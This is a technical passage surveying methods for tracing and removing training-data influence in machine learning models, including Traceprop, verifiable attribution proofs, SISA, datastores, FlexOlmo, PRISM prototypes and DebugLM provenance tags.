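### Saving gradients during training

Even a perfect proof of which data a model was trained on doesn't show how each example affected the model. ProvQML logs every contribution to a model's weights, but only for linear models. Traceprop, by Nautiyal, applies a similar idea to neural networks. Training already computes gradients from which each example's share can be recovered, but then discards them. Traceprop saves a compressed copy of each example's gradient, along with the file and row the example came from and the curvature statistics that K-FAC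 needs. This keeps the record of each example's origin together with the data needed to estimate its influence.

When Nautiyal fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters, recording the run added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of an existing tool, LogIX. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two models used different numerical precision, so the figures don't show how the overhead grows with model size.

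Recording the gradients during training did not make the estimates more accurate. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX had 0.639, a difference well within the uncertainty. Nautiyal presents Traceprop as a faster way to get estimates of the same quality.

The saved gradients didn't help on some tasks. One can look for mislabeled examples by ranking examples by their estimated influence on their own loss, but the uncorrected version of this ranking was identical to ranking by gradient size, and a more elaborate version did slightly worse. For planted backdoors, comparing the model's internal states worked better than any of the gradient methods. On the 160-million-parameter model where no method's results could be distinguished from noise, Nautiyal suspects there was little influence to detect, because a pretrained model hardly depends on any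 single fine-tuning example.

### Checking an attribution computed by someone else

Suppose a developer pays contributors in proportion to their attribution scores. Few others can afford to compute the scores, and the developer has an incentive to cheat. A contributor could retrain the model on some random subsets of the data and measure how well the scores predict the results. But if the mean squared error is 0.22, the contributor can't tell whether the scores are bad or the behavior is hard to predict with a linear function, so a developer who halved every score to save money might go unnoticed.

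Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, solve this by comparing the error with the lowest error that any linear scores could achieve. Saunshi and colleagues had shown how to estimate that minimum from models trained on overlapping subsets, without finding the best scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the developer a list of random subsets and seeds.
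2. The developer trains a model on each one and returns the models with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier retrains a secret random selection of the models to check that the developer did the work honestly.
4. The verifier estimates the error of the scores and the lowest possible error, and rejects the scores if the gap is too large.

If the scores' error is more than ε above the minimum, the verifier accepts them with probability at most δ, no matter how much computing power the developer has. The number of models the verifier has to train grows as log(1/δ)/ε² and does not depend on the size of the dataset. The developer's list grows as log(1/δ)/ε³. With ε and δ both at 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the verifier would train about 1,200 models and the developer about 24,000. At $73 per GPT-2-level model, the verifier's share would cost nearly $90,000. That is far less than the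 cost of computing the scores from scratch for a large dataset, but more than most contributors could afford, and the same check on a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive.

The guarantee also covers only the total error, so individual contributors can still be cheated. Suppose the behavior has a variance of 1 over random halves of the data, and 50,000 images contribute equally and additively to it. Halving every score raises the squared error by 0.25, which the verifier would catch. Setting the scores of 2,500 images to zero raises it by only 0.05, which the guarantee permits even though the contributors of those images would get nothing.

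### Shards and datastores

All these methods record or check an ordinary training run, in which every example affects shared parameters. Developers can also design a model to keep its sources separate. An early example is the unlearning method SISA. As Thudi and colleagues describe it, SISA divides the training data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model for its shard.

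This removal is exact because the other models were not trained on the example. Removing an entire shard is even easier, since the developer can just leave out its model. If the combined model averages the outputs of ten shard models, ten training runs are enough to compute the retraining function for all 1,023 non-empty combinations of shards. An ordinary model would need a separate run for each combination.

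The disadvantage is that each model learns from only a tenth of the data. If an answer requires combining a page in one shard with a page in another, none of the ten models may learn it. Removing pages can also require a lot of computation. If the forty bridge pages are spread randomly over ten shards, each shard has only about a 1.5% chance of containing none of them, so removing all forty will usually mean retraining all ten.

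A datastore allows much finer removal. Some language models look up similar passages in a stored collection while they write, and mix the words that followed those passages into their predictions. Suppose the lookup and the model's parameters each get half the weight. If all the passages the lookup finds give the bridge's date as 1932, and the parameters alone give "1932" a probability of 2%, the combined probability is 51%. If someone deletes one page, another of the forty takes its place. If someone deletes all forty and no other passage the lookup finds suggests that date, the probability falls to 1%. This requires no retraining, and the result is exactly what the model would have predicted if the pages had never been in the datastore.

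The guarantee doesn't cover the parameters. If they were trained on the same forty pages and gave "1932" a probability of 90%, deleting those pages from the datastore would still leave a combined probability of 45%. For exact removal, the developer has to keep removable text out of training, which limits what the parameters can learn. The lookups also take time and storage.

### Independently trained experts

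*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole datasets separate but stores them in parameters. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several small networks called experts and a router chooses which of them process each token. Training starts from a model trained on public text. Each data owner copies the public model's experts and trains the copies on private data, keeping the public experts and all the shared layers frozen. Each owner also trains an entry for the router. The experts can then be combined into one model without joint training.

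Since no expert trains on another owner's data, removing an expert leaves the same model that would have existed if its owner had never taken part. Shi and colleagues tested this design with seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts. Including or leaving out each of the seven experts gives 128 possible models without further training. Data in the public model can't be removed in this way.

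An optional step weakens the guarantee. After the merge, the developer can improve the router by training all its entries together on public documents that each owner selects for their resemblance to the private data. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining entries still reflect the documents chosen to resemble that owner's data. The developer would have to repeat the step without those documents, or skip it altogether, to make removal exact.

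The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time. Adding the experts raised the average score over 31 tasks by 41% relative to the public model, mostly because of the extra data. FlexOlmo also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together with the same amount of training computation. This comparison is a better test of the effect of separation, which did not visibly reduce quality at this scale. The result may differ for thousands of small datasets, each of which would need its own expert.

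On some benchmarks, no single private dataset improved the public model's score, but several together did. Testing each dataset alone would make them all look useless for those tasks. FlexOlmo allows the combinations to be tested too.

### Prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, separate the last step of a prediction instead of the training data. Before choosing the next token, an ordinary language model summarizes the context as a list of numbers, z. Their architecture, PRISM, approximates z as a weighted sum of a few learned lists called prototypes and keeps the remainder, r. If W is the matrix that turns z into scores for each possible token, then

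Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ,

where pᵢ is a prototype and aᵢ, which is never negative, measures how strongly the context activates it. Suppose "1932" has a score of 6, of which one prototype supplies 3, another 2 and the remainder 1. Switching off the first prototype lowers the score to exactly 3. Ley and colleagues used this to suppress unwanted behaviors without further training.

The split is exact, but it divides the score among prototypes and a remainder, not among training examples. Training pulls each prototype toward the model's internal states on real text, so a person can look up passages that resemble a given prototype. To estimate which passages influenced a prediction, Ley and colleagues still use influence functions, restricted to the prototypes. They also hold the remainder and the set of active prototypes fixed, although different training data would change both. Switching off a prototype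 doesn't show how the model would have turned out without the passages near it, since those passages also helped train the rest of the network.

The main gain is speed, since scoring with saved prototype data was 470 times faster than EK-FAC on a model with 124 million parameters. Ley and colleagues found that the resulting rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, though they don't treat EK-FAC as ground truth. Models of this kind with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters either beat comparable ordinary models on average or came within 2.5 percentage points of them, a small loss given that their predictions are easier to inspect.

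### Whether a self-reported tag is provenance

*DebugLM* trains the model to output the source of its answers. Each fine-tuning dataset gets a tag. Training uses two versions of every example, the original and one with a special debug token at the start and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer can later use the debug token to get a tag for any new answer.

The researchers tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models, using five datasets and two stages of fine-tuning. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the tag of the dataset the question came from about 96% of the time. But the main experiments didn't remove a dataset and retrain to see whether the answers changed.

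A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained to assign answers to datasets, was correct about 98% of the time. It had no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answers, so the text alone was enough. High accuracy on this task therefore doesn't show that DebugLM has any special knowledge of where its answers came from.

The paper argues that it does, because DebugLM still gave mostly correct tags when the answers were single letters, while the text-matching methods failed. But DebugLM also reads the question, which may be enough to identify the dataset. It was also 100% accurate on newly worded questions about fictitious authors from one of the datasets, so the tags don't depend on exact wording, though a good topic classifier could do the same.

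The results for WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, suggest that a tag can be right by this measure and still be misleading about causes. One of the models, Qwen-3-8B, answered 77.1% of these questions correctly before this fine-tuning and 78.2% afterward. The fine-tuned model gave every answer the WMDP tag, but most of its ability probably came from earlier training, which had no tag. It is therefore hard to read the tag as a record of where the answers came from, although this comparison isn't a removal experiment, because the other datasets changed the model too.

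A self-reported tag is thus the model's prediction of an origin record, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other output. The paper warns that someone could train a model to give false tags. The tags may still be useful for sorting many bad answers by the dataset each most resembles, before a more demanding test.

DebugLM can also refuse to answer questions from a chosen dataset. It did so almost every time, and almost never refused questions from the other datasets. The parameters stay the same, so this hides the dataset's effects without removing them. Average accuracy on the five tasks was higher when models learned the tags than after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because DebugLM trains on two versions of each example. However, one model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 74.9% to 68.3%.

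### Compared with setting a token to zero

In a positive query, setting a record's token to 0 gives the exact result of deleting that record, and one polynomial covers every combination of deletions. The designs match this to different degrees:

| Design | Exact removal without retraining | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| SISA | Any combination of shards | Each model learns from only part of the data |
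| Datastore | Any stored entries, but nothing from the parameters | Parameters cannot learn from removable text |
| FlexOlmo | Any combination of the private datasets, before joint router training | Better than joint training in the reported comparison |
| PRISM | A prototype's direct contribution to a score, but no training data | At most 2.5 points below ordinary models on average |
| DebugLM | None | Higher average accuracy on the five tasks |

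SISA, datastores and FlexOlmo allow real deletion, which remains exact even when it is large or makes a behavior appear. They don't need a formula for how the sources interact, because one can run the model without a source and measure the result. Each combination of sources requires a new run, which takes more computation than evaluating a polynomial but far less than training.

These guarantees apply only to the model with separated sources. A developer couldn't use them to infer what an ordinary model trained on the same data would do, just as exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbor classifier don't apply to a neural network. This limitation doesn't matter if the separated model is the one people use.

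A more serious limitation of SISA and FlexOlmo is that someone has to choose the units before training. A database can give every record its own token and let the user decide later which records to delete together. Dropping one FlexOlmo expert would remove the wrong date for the bridge only if all forty pages were in that expert's dataset, and it would also remove everything else the expert had learned.
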